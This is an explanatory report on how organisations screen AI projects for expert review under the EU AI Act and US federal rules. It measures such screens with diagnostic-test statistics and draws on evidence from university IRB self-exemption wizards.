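# Escalation triggers for high-risk AI uses: how well non-experts screen, and which designs miss fewer cases

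## What is an escalation trigger, and which AI uses must it catch?

An escalation trigger is a stated condition that sends any project meeting it from a first screen to expert review. Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) rely on these triggers because their lawyers and compliance staff cannot read every proposal. A screener closer to the work, such as a project lead, a buyer or a clinician, answers a few questions about the project, and the answers determine whether a specialist looks at it. The screener usually has no legal training. The screen exists mainly to catch high-risk uses, which are AI uses that carry special duties under the applicable law or policy. A missed case is a project that needed expert review and did not get it, and a false alarm is a project that went to review without needing it.

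Suppose a hospital in the European Union (EU) is hiring nurses, and the head of nursing asks the purchasing office to order software that sorts job applications. A purchasing officer fills in the hospital's intake form, which has questions on whether the product contains AI, whether it handles data about people and whether it plays a part in deciding who gets a job. In this hospital, a yes to the last question is an escalation trigger, which sends the form to the compliance office. A lawyer there reads the vendor's documents and works out what the law requires, and the hospital's management then decides whether to buy. If the purchasing officer answers no, the order goes through and becomes a cleared case, the term for any project that the screen lets pass, rightly or wrongly.

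The hospital's purchasing officer only has to notice that a lawyer should review the tool, not settle its legal status. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the provider, here the vendor, classifies the tool, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the classification. The hospital is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

The vendor's description may not help him, because "sorts applications" could describe software that is legally high-risk or software that is not. The main guide to the distinction is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May. In its employment examples, software that scores applicants' answers or ranks candidates is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. Software that arranges CV contents in a searchable database, confirms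 a professional registration or books interviews is not.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes the Medical Devices Regulation, so diagnostic software can be high-risk under this article.

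A component can count as a safety component even if safety is not its purpose. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the example of a system that times lift doors for efficiency, which may qualify because a malfunction could injure people nearby. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The lift-door system would presumably still qualify under that exception.

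The hospital's hiring tool qualifies as high-risk through the other route, Article 6(2) with Annex III. The Annex names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it covers only the particular uses it lists, and the list is closed until the Commission amends it. Point 4(a) covers the recruitment and selection of people. A tool that flags discriminatory wording in job adverts falls outside this point, even if the same recruiter uses it, because it doesn't select anyone.

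Classification under this route depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help a provider that advertises the system for recruitment. If a provider markets a general-purpose system broadly without consistently limiting its uses, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses.

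### The filter, and how profiling defeats it

Some systems with a listed use can leave the category again. Under the Article 6(3) filter, a provider may treat such a system as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a nurse's registration number against the official register.
- (b) It improves the result of a finished human activity, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed assessment. A substantially different answer would be a replacement, which the condition does not allow.
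- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An audit of old hiring decisions on anonymised data fits.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files before anyone assesses them.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The condition for narrow procedural tasks is unlikely to cover scoring or ranking, or labelling documents "useful" or "less useful". A specific recommendation on a case is not preparatory. The boundary between (a) and (d) is less clear, because the Commission's example of a CV organiser describes a narrow procedural task but cites point (d). The slip doesn't change the outcome, since meeting either condition is enough, but it suggests that a purchasing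 officer might find these terms hard to apply if the form used them.

A system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk if it meets none of the four conditions, or if it profiles people, regardless of which conditions it meets. The Act uses the EU data protection law definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Predicting how well an applicant would do the job counts as profiling, but grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. Osborne Clarke observes that AI systems in recruitment usually profile in some way, so the hospital's vendor is unlikely to be able to use the filter for anything beyond clerical functions.

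On the Commission's reading, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if the provider adds a person to approve each output, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Splitting the product into harmless modules does not avoid the classification either. If a CV reader and a matching engine together influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as one system, and it treats linked AI agents the same way.

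The Commission treats the filter's four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of how risky a system is. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, instead describe the conditions as indications that a system poses no significant risk, and find no general criteria in the provision. On that view, the classification depends more on the judgement of whoever makes it.

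On either view, applying the filter means making a legal judgement from another company's documents. But the purchasing officer can usually find out whether a tool plays a part in hiring. This is a good reason to set the trigger at the listed use, before the filter is applied, and to accept some false alarms over interview schedulers.

### Dates and unfinished guidance

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Partly because technical standards were late, the July amendment postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines, and only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

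If a system is already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties start to apply, those duties will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. So a hiring tool that the hospital buys today could be a high-risk system and carry no high-risk duties for years.

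The classification guidelines are unfinished as well. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft also predates the July amendment, so its passages on safety components may change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

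### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US government calls a similar category "high-impact AI". A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to apply minimum risk practices to it, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025) notes that this single category replaced the previous administration's several tiers and includes decisions on access to employment. According to a summary on Mondaq, uses in patient diagnosis and treatment are presumed high-impact. A federal veterans' hospital would have to follow the memorandum, but a private hospital would not.

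As in the EU, a use stays in the category even if a human oversees the decision. But the threshold may be higher than the EU's, which is whether the output materially influences the decision. A CV score that is one input among several could meet that test without being "a principal basis" for who gets the job.

The US and EU schemes also differ in how a use that falls in a listed category can be excluded. A US agency official who decides that a use presumed high-impact is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time. An EU provider that relies on the filter assesses its own system, although it must document the assessment and register the system. The US scheme also has a gap, because it exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices once the chief AI officer certifies them.

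### The same problem in research ethics

Hospitals and universities have run a comparable first screen on research projects for decades. The US rules, known as the Common Rule, date from 1991, and federal departments last overhauled them in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The reviewing body is the institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in other countries. A study can end up at one of four levels, three of which have a rough counterpart in the AI Act.

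| Level | What happens to the study | Nearest counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Not human-subjects research | It falls outside the rules, and the IRB has no role | A product that is not an AI system, or has no high-risk use |
| Exempt research | It fits a listed low-risk category and skips ordinary review; some categories need a limited IRB check of privacy safeguards | A listed use that passes the Article 6(3) filter |
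| Expedited review | The chair or an experienced member reviews a minimal-risk study without a meeting | None |
| Full board review | The committee discusses the study and votes at a meeting | A high-risk system with all its duties |

Suppose the head of nursing at an American hospital wants to know why her staff leave. If she counts resignations for next year's budget, she is not doing research. An anonymous survey for publication would probably be exempt. A study of stress on night shifts that takes small blood samples from healthy volunteers could go through expedited review. A trial of a new sleeping drug would go to the full board.

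The Common Rule does not prescribe who decides that a study is exempt, or how. In 2015 the departments proposed requiring investigators and institutions to make these decisions in specified ways, and planned a decision tool to help. Many commenters worried that investigators would have too much leeway to judge their own research, and several complained that they could not assess the tool without seeing it. The final rule dropped the requirement. An institution can leave the decision to its IRB office or allow self-determination, in which researchers decide for themselves, usually with a form, that a study is exempt or is not research. Self-determination is the closest parallel to the purchasing officer and his intake form, and much of the usable evidence on first screens comes from it.

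### How far the comparison holds

In both fields, the applicant has an interest in the answer. A researcher who wants to start recruiting would rather be exempt. Gasiola and colleagues argue that providers and deployers have similar reasons to seek a lower risk class, and might adjust the measurable features of a system to get one, which they call "risk hacking". They argue from incentives and do not show how often this happens. Osborne Clarke points out that providers also face some pressure the other way, because customers will not buy a system if they disagree with its classification. That pressure depends on customers recognising a wrong classification, and in the hospital the person best placed to object is a purchasing officer whose colleague wants the tool.

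Both screens also depend on legal definitions, which do not always match a layperson's sense of danger. A program that ranks CVs may feel like office software, but it is legally high-risk. An upsetting interview with a bereaved family may not count as research if the hospital conducts it only to improve its own service.

Serious cases are probably a minority in both fields, too. The Commission describes Annex III as a limited set of uses that excludes most AI systems, even within the eight areas. When few projects need review, a form that cleared every project would be right most of the time but miss every serious case, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many cases a screen misses.

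The comparison is weaker in other respects. Researchers work with categories that institutions have applied for decades, and they generally know that they need the IRB's approval or an exemption before they start. The EU's categories have already changed once before taking effect, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the Annex III list. A buyer may not know that a product contains AI, or that anyone in the hospital reviews AI products. Researchers also design the study they describe on the form, while the purchasing officer describes somebody else's product from its sales material. Error rates from research ethics are therefore more likely to overstate an AI screen's accuracy than to understate it, though no study establishes this.

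The largest difference comes after clearance. A research protocol is a fixed text, and investigators need the IRB's approval before they change an approved study, but software can change without anyone filling in a new form. The hospital might buy a tool that only files applications by ward, and the vendor might add a "best match" score in an update a year later. Or staff might start pasting CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asking it for the top five candidates. If the chatbot's provider had clearly excluded recruitment, the hospital may have changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1) of the Act, that can make the hospital the provider, with a provider's duties.

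## How do we measure the cases a screen misses?

To measure a screen, we need to know whether it escalated or cleared each project and whether each project needed expert review. The hospital's intake form already records the screen's decision. To establish whether a project needed review, an expert classifies the same project, and this reference judgement serves as the correct answer for scoring the screener. Sorting projects by both facts gives the same four-cell table that medical researchers use to compare a quick test with a more reliable one.

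Suppose the hospital's form screens 1,000 projects, and only the 50 high-risk ones need review. The base rate, the share of all projects that need review, is then 5%. Suppose the form also escalates 80% of the projects that need review and clears 90% of those that do not.

| | Needed review | Did not need review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 40 | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 (missed cases) | 855 | 865 |
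| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts. Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns, and the other two come from the rows.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of projects needing review that the screen escalates | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of projects not needing review that the screen clears | 855 / 950 = 90% |
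| Positive predictive value | Share of escalated projects that needed review | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| False omission rate | Share of cleared cases that needed review | 10 / 865 = 1.2% |

The compliance office can calculate the positive predictive value from its own files, because its lawyers read all 135 escalated projects and find that 40 are high-risk. That figure does not measure how many cases the screen misses. The ten missed cases are among the 865 cleared projects, which nobody reviews again unless the hospital has experts check a sample.

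The false omission rate is easy to misread without the base rate. *The Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spatial Care Path*, a paper on disease testing, suggests setting a tolerance for it, such as 5%. If the hospital used a 5% tolerance, it could clear all 1,000 projects without reading them and still meet it, because 50 of the 1,000 are high-risk. The screen lowers the share of high-risk projects from 5% of all submissions to 1.2% of those it clears, but it still misses one high-risk project in five.

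Both row measures also change with the base rate, as Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. If 200 of the 1,000 projects needed review, the same screen would have a positive predictive value of 67% and a false omission rate of 5.3%. A personnel department and a facilities department could therefore report very different figures even if their forms were equally good. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable in practice, but acknowledge that they can also vary with the population tested. I expect such variation with intake forms, since a department whose high-risk projects are mostly borderline will probably miss more of them.

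### Why accuracy is the wrong score

The screen in the example gets 895 of 1,000 projects right, so it is 89.5% accurate. Clearing every project would be 95% accurate but would miss all 50 high-risk ones. Percentage agreement between the screener and the expert is the same measure, so it can also be high when a screen misses every high-risk project.

The cause is the base rate. For every project that needs review, 19 don't, so a percentage point of specificity adds 19 times as much to accuracy as a percentage point of sensitivity. If the hospital rewrote its form and caught all 50 high-risk projects, accuracy would rise by only one percentage point.

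Counting total errors can favour the wrong screen, even when both screens are reasonable. *Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) compares two hypothetical tests on 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. Test A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and Test B has the reverse. Test B makes 80 errors and Test A makes 170, so B looks much better, but B misses 40 ill people and A misses only 10. If these were intake forms, choosing A would mean 120 more false alarms and 30 fewer misses, or four extra false alarms for each missed case avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

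Sensitivity can also mislead on its own, because a form that escalates everything has a sensitivity of 100%. With most screens, moving the threshold can raise either sensitivity or specificity while lowering the other. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with a prostate cancer marker in 2,162 men. At a low cut-off, the marker flagged 99.6% of the men with significant cancer but cleared only 3% of the men without it. At a cut-off three times as high, it flagged only 72% of the men with significant cancer but cleared 57% of the men without it. An intake form also has a threshold, such as the number of worrying answers that triggers an escalation, so anyone reporting its sensitivity should report its specificity too.

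The precision of a sensitivity figure depends on how many of the screened projects needed review, not on the total number screened. If a screen catches 40 of 50 such projects, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 8 of 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the screen could be good or could miss half its cases. High-risk projects are probably uncommon, so a test on a few dozen ordinary projects will include too few of them to estimate sensitivity precisely.

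Some studies of AI screening do not report enough data for this calculation. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large company classify AI systems with a web tool based on the AI Act. They logged time and clicks, asked users how confident they felt, and saw several people misclassify systems, but they report no error rate. Users' confidence cannot replace an error rate, because a screener can confidently answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", and the missed case then looks like any other cleared one.

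### Where a case gets lost

So far the example has covered only projects for which someone filled in the form. A head of nursing who pastes CVs into a chatbot may never fill one in. The purchasing officer may fill it in but answer no to the hiring question, because the vendor's brochure describes the software only as a product that "sorts applications". Or he may answer correctly, but the hospital signs the contract before anyone in the compliance office reads the form. All three projects needed expert review and did not get it, but an audit of the completed forms would find only the purchasing officer's wrong answer.

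Suppose that 80% of the projects needing review reach the form, that the form escalates 85% of those, and that a lawyer reviews 90% of the escalated ones in time. These rates are illustrative. Multiplying them gives the sensitivity of the whole system:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.61

Of 50 high-risk projects, 40 reach the form, 34 go on to the compliance office and about 31 get a review. The hospital therefore misses about 19, which gives the whole system a sensitivity of about 62%, although the form's own sensitivity is 85%. If the form flagged every high-risk project it received, the system's sensitivity would rise only to about 72%, and about 14 projects would still be missed. Getting every project to the existing form would raise it more, to about 77%.

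The rates can be multiplied only if each one describes the cases that got through the previous stage. The 85% applies to projects that people thought to submit. Projects that bypass the form may be harder to recognise as AI or as high-risk, so if the hospital persuaded staff to submit them, the form's catch rate might fall.

The middle rate depends on both the form's questions and the person answering them. Medical tests that a specialist has to read raise a similar problem. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) distinguish the accuracy of a test alone from the accuracy of the test and its interpreter together. The combined accuracy is lower in their analysis of brain-wave recordings. They argue that the combined figure is the one that matters clinically when nobody can use the test without interpreting it.

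Tests of compliance software often measure only the tool. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools that help users apply the AI Act. For the eight that use questionnaires, the researchers wrote six scenarios, translated them into answers themselves and collected 48 reports. This is a fair way to examine how a tool handles carefully prepared answers, and the researchers found enough faults to warn of a false sense of compliance. But it does not test what a purchasing officer would enter. The set was also not built to estimate sensitivity, since only one of the six scenarios, a system for screening CVs, was meant to be high-risk.

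### When the experts are wrong

All these calculations rely on the reference judgement being correct, but experts disagree about the AI Act, more in some cases than in others. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to rate the risk level of two systems. All five rated a CV-ranking tool high-risk. For a tool that outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell.

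If the reference judgement is the legal class, a screener's score on the scanning tool depends on which expert the researchers asked. But a trigger only has to identify systems that a lawyer should review, and all five answers imply that the scanning tool is one. A prohibited system needs a lawyer at least as much as a high-risk one does, and an expert's inability to tell is itself a reason for review. Anyone measuring a screen should therefore decide in advance which question the experts will answer, because the choice changes the counts. For example, a form that escalates an interview scheduler raises a false alarm if the experts are asked whether the scheduler is high-risk, but it may be correct if they are asked whether someone needed to check.

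Small expert errors can do surprising damage when the base rate is low. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for the effect, which apply directly to the 1,000 projects. Suppose the experts recognise 90% of the projects that need review and wrongly mark 5% of the others:

- They correctly mark 45 of the 50 high-risk projects, and the screen escalated 36 of those.
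- They wrongly mark 47.5 of the other 950 on average, and the screen escalated 4.75 of those.
- The screen's measured sensitivity is therefore (36 + 4.75) / (45 + 47.5), or 44%.

The screener's true sensitivity is 80%. Measured sensitivity is lower because more than half of the projects the experts marked for review did not need it, and the screener correctly cleared most of those, which count as misses. Measured specificity hardly changes, at 89.6%.

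Sherwin's formulas assume that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently, which he considers reasonable when the two work by different mechanisms. But if the screener, a purchasing officer, and the reference expert, a lawyer, both read a sales brochure that leaves out a ranking function, both will call the product harmless, and the table will count a miss as a correct clearance. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on whether the test and the reference err on the same patients. To reduce shared errors, the reference experts should see more than the screener saw, such as the product itself or its technical documentation.

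Forcing experts to answer yes or no can also distort the results. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, warn that requiring panels of clinicians to give a firm verdict on every patient hides real uncertainty, which can bias the measured accuracy of the test. For an AI screen, researchers could let experts answer "unclear" and calculate sensitivity twice, once counting the unclear projects as needing review and once leaving them out.

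### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check a reference judgement by having several experts classify the same projects independently. The share of projects they agree on is a poor summary, for the same reason that accuracy is. Suppose two lawyers each mark 5 of 100 projects as high-risk, with only 2 in common. They agree on 94 projects, 92 that both cleared and 2 that both marked, but they disagree on 6 of the 8 that either of them marked.

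Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two lawyers each marked 5% of projects at random, both would mark a given project with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both would clear it with probability 0.95 × 0.95. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. With observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

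Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for the two lawyers it is also about 0.37. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) gives flexibility as its advantage, because it works with any number of raters, ordered scales and missing data. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test set for language models that assess compliance with the AI Act, three legal experts judged each excerpt of technical documentation and reached an alpha of 0.651. The paper calls this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts had trained for the task and were judging compliance, so the figure may not apply to a quick decision about whether a project needs review.

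Alpha can be low even when experts mostly agree. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also asked their experts whether 15 facts that a tool had drawn from the two systems' documentation were right. The experts said yes in 62 of 72 answers, and a majority accepted each fact, yet alpha was −0.03. When nearly every answer is the same, the agreement expected by chance is already very high, so a few scattered noes are enough to bring alpha down to zero. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with fixed labels such as "substantial" because the same value can mean different things at different base rates.

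Small samples also make the coefficients unstable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.74 when smaller disagreements counted for less. Changing a single rating would have moved the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. A study that reports agreement should also give the raw counts and a confidence interval.

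When a screen is scored against the experts with kappa, a miss and a false alarm count as equal disagreements, so a screen that misses more cases can score higher. Of Habibzadeh's two tests, Test A has a kappa of 0.59 and Test B has 0.75, although Test B misses four times as many cases. Kappa does distinguish a screen that clears everything, which scores 0, from the hospital's form, which scores 0.39.

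## How accurately do researchers judge whether their own studies need review?

The main test of how well researchers screen their own studies is a pilot that the Federal Demonstration Partnership ran from 2014 to 2017. The partnership is a joint effort by 10 US federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, and it works to reduce grant paperwork. It built an online form, called a wizard, that uses an investigator's answers about a study to classify it as exempt or not. Ten volunteer universities put 542 case studies through the wizard, and each university's IRB judged the same studies separately.

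Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a page of instructions for its researchers, describes the procedure at one of the ten. An investigator preparing an ordinary IRB application followed a link to the wizard, entered the study's title, purpose and record number, and answered the questions that applied. The wizard returned an unofficial determination and a code, which the investigator pasted into the application. An IRB staff member then made the official decision, which served as the reference judgement for the investigator's screening.

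Investigators at Temple gained nothing by slanting their answers towards "exempt", because their applications went to the IRB anyway. This probably made their answers more honest than they would be in a system that acted on them, though it may also have made them more careless. The procedure also left out people who never contact the IRB, such as a researcher who wrongly believes that her interviews are not research and so never opens an application form or sees the link.

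In the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to use the wizard. It fully processed 264 of the 542 cases, and its decision matched the IRB's in 81% of them. It flagged roughly 30% of all cases for a closer look because they might involve vulnerable people such as children or prisoners, a conflicting relationship such as a teacher studying her own students, or another concern. It flagged another 120 because the answers contained anomalies, which suggested that investigators were struggling with the federal definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

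These groups appear not to overlap. Subtracting the 264 processed cases and the 120 anomalies from 542 leaves 158, or 29%, which fits the "roughly 30%".

| What the wizard did | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Processed the case fully and gave a verdict | 264 | 49% |
| Flagged the people involved, a relationship or another concern | about 158 | 29% |
| Flagged anomalous answers about the definitions | 120 | 22% |

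The 81% therefore describes only about half of the studies, and probably the easier half. In a live system, the flagged studies would go to the IRB, so staff would still read about 51% of submissions. That is a reasonable way to avoid missed cases, but the association doesn't report how many of the flagged studies needed review, so the amount of unnecessary review is unknown.

### From 81% to 94%

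The association suggests that agreement "might have been as high as 94%". That figure excludes two kinds of disagreement found in a case-by-case review. In at least 10 cases, the university applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and in up to 23 cases, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories.

A match rate of 81% means about 214 matches and 50 disagreements. The following results count the two groups as matches, one after the other.

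| What counts as a match | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The wizard and the IRB gave the same answer | 214 / 264 | 81% |
| The same, plus 10 cases of stricter local rules | 224 / 264 | 85% |
| The same, plus 23 investigator misunderstandings | 247 / 264 | 94% |

The 94% estimates how often the wizard would match the IRB if every investigator understood the categories. It is useful for checking whether the wizard's logic follows the regulations. But an organisation that relies on non-experts can't exclude their misunderstandings, because those are the errors it needs to know about. The adjustments support a figure of at most 85% for the form and its user together, and 17 disagreements remain unexplained after both adjustments.

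The 81% figure is also defensible. If a university's own policy required review and the wizard's verdict was "exempt", the investigator would have skipped a review that the university wanted. The wizard would have missed a case under the policy, even though its verdict was correct under federal law. A hospital whose AI policy is stricter than the AI Act would also have to choose between the law and its policy as the standard before scoring its screeners, and it would probably want them to follow the policy.

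The misunderstandings look more common once the anomalies are included. Excluding the roughly 158 cases that the wizard flagged for other reasons leaves 384. Investigators seem to have misread a definition in 120 of those and an exempt category in up to 23 more, for a total of up to 143 (37%). The wizard detected most of these errors because the investigators' answers were inconsistent. It could not detect the error if an investigator misread a definition and then answered every later question consistently with that misreading.

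### Which way the errors ran

The association's article summarises the pilot's final report (Schneider and McCutcheon, 2018) but doesn't divide the 50 disagreements into missed cases and false alarms, so readers can't calculate the wizard's sensitivity from it. The range of possible values is wide. For example, if 40 of the 264 processed studies needed review, both of the results below would produce 81% agreement.

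| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 35 |
| False alarms | 40 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 30 / 40 = 75% | 5 / 40 = 13% |
| Specificity | 184 / 224 = 82% | 209 / 224 = 93% |

Two details suggest that at least some of the disagreements were missed cases. Where a university applied stricter criteria than the federal rules, its IRB presumably wanted a review that the wizard did not require. The association also acknowledges that the wizard did not screen well enough for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies whose data could identify people. An investigator could therefore have answered every question correctly and still received the wrong result. The designers have since added questions on such topics.

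Whether 81% is a good result depends on how many of the processed studies were exempt. Christine DeLussey, who supervises IRB operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, estimated in an interview for *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) that about 10% of the studies investigators submit as exempt do not qualify. If the pilot's 264 studies had the same mix, a wizard that answered "exempt" every time would have matched the IRB in about 90% of them.

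DeLussey's estimate is also the closest thing to an error rate for researchers who classify their studies without a wizard. It corresponds to the false omission rate, the share of supposedly exempt studies that needed more review, but it is a rough figure from one hospital. It does not measure sensitivity, because DeLussey did not estimate how many non-exempt studies investigators correctly submit for fuller review. The most common errors at the hospital involved studies of existing patient records.

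DeLussey's explanation is that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight. Erica Heath, a retired IRB director, thinks they mostly misunderstand the definitions, both when they apply for the wrong level of review and when they do not apply at all. "I don't think people are trying to get away with things," Heath told Young. Both could be right, since a researcher who hopes for an exemption may interpret an unclear definition in her own favour. The pilot's 120 anomalies support Heath's explanation more directly, because those investigators had no evident reason to give inconsistent answers.

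Some researchers make the opposite mistake and file requests they do not need to file. *Is it a study or not?* (2015), a trade article about Cornell University, reports that researchers there complained in a 2013 survey that they did not always know which form to fill in. Amita Verma, who directed Cornell's research integrity office, said that they often failed to realise that their projects did not count as research under the rules. They also routinely requested exemptions for work on existing data that did not need one. Cornell responded with two decision trees, which it revised after a couple of months of comments from researchers and IRB members. Several other universities had already told Cornell that they planned to borrow the trees, but the article reports no test of whether people reached the right answer with them.

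The exempt categories have also changed since the pilot. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, the old rules exempted a survey only if the data were essentially anonymous, or if the researcher protected confidentiality indefinitely and the answers posed no substantial non-physical risk. The revised rules can also exempt a survey that collects identifiable data if it has adequate safeguards and passes a limited IRB review. A researcher screening a survey today may therefore have to recognise a kind of exemption that the pilot's investigators never had to consider.

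### Who decides that a study is exempt

The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees compliance, advises in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* against letting investigators decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. The 2015 proposal would have departed sharply from that advice by having a federal web tool determine whether a study was exempt, based on the investigator's answers.

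The departments left the tool out of the 2017 final rule. According to the Association for Psychological Science, this was partly because no such tool was in wide use. The pilot might have helped fill that gap, but its final report did not come out until 2018. Universities have since made their own arrangements, which vary widely.

Some universities have staff decide whether a study is exempt. Researchers at the University of Oregon can check a study with a form, but the university's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* forbid them to start until the compliance office has documented the exemption. University of Nevada, Reno's *Exempt Review and Approval* likewise has staff issue the determination letter.

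Others let software decide within narrow limits. Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes a system that automatically certifies simple projects, such as anonymous surveys and taste tests of ordinary food. The form has only closed questions, and both the lead researcher and the department chair sign it. Researchers cannot use the wizard if the study involves children, prisoners or the researcher's subordinates, has outside funding or outside team members, or presents a conflict of interest. Those studies need a regular application, though some will turn out to be exempt.

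The University of Utah's *Exempt Research* (2025) describes a similar "guided exemption", which covers certain surveys and interviews with adults and some analyses of existing data. The application system offers it to investigators whose answers qualify. They cannot request it, but they can choose a human reviewer instead. If an algorithm grants the exemption, no reviewer looks at the study.

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have the most freedom. Under UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination Process*, they may begin as soon as they submit the form, and the IRB will not review it. The university used to email them to confirm that it had registered the study, but it stopped in 2023 because researchers mistook the email for IRB approval and waited for it before starting. Some evidently had not understood that the decision was theirs.

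UC Irvine's *Do You Need IRB Review* lets researchers determine that their own studies are exempt only in the first few exempt categories, with exceptions. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) has a similar scheme and a long list of exclusions, including research abroad, studies that set out to recruit pregnant women or prisoners, and topics such as suicide or illegal behaviour. Merced seems to have adapted Irvine's procedure, because parts of its text still refer to Irvine's healthcare staff.

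No university appears to have published an audit of the studies its researchers exempted themselves, but at least two collect the information needed for one. UC Irvine's research protections office checks self-determined studies for quality and contacts researchers when it finds a problem, but it gives no results. At Iowa State, researchers who have finished the wizard must submit a written description of their study. They receive a certificate on submission, so a study can begin before the university compares the description with their answers. If the two conflict, the university revokes the certificate. A count of those revocations would show how often researchers' answers contradicted their own descriptions, which is close to the error rate that the pilot left unclear. Iowa State plans to scale back the comparison once it has confirmed that the form works.

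A federal list of compliance failures (OHRP, 2009), which was later expanded, includes research that needed IRB review but went ahead without it. The linked letters went to Boston University Medical Center in 2013 and East Tennessee State University in 2014, among others. The list shows that missed cases occur, but it gives no rate and does not connect them with researchers' own decisions about whether their studies needed review.

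### Quality-improvement projects

Hospital staff also screen their own work when they decide whether a project is research at all. Suppose a ward tries a new handover sheet and counts medication errors before and after. If the staff only want to make their own ward safer, the project is quality improvement, and the Common Rule does not apply. If they designed it to produce knowledge that other hospitals could use, it is research. Mistaking research for quality improvement can matter more than wrongly judging it exempt, because the project is then treated as if no research rules apply.

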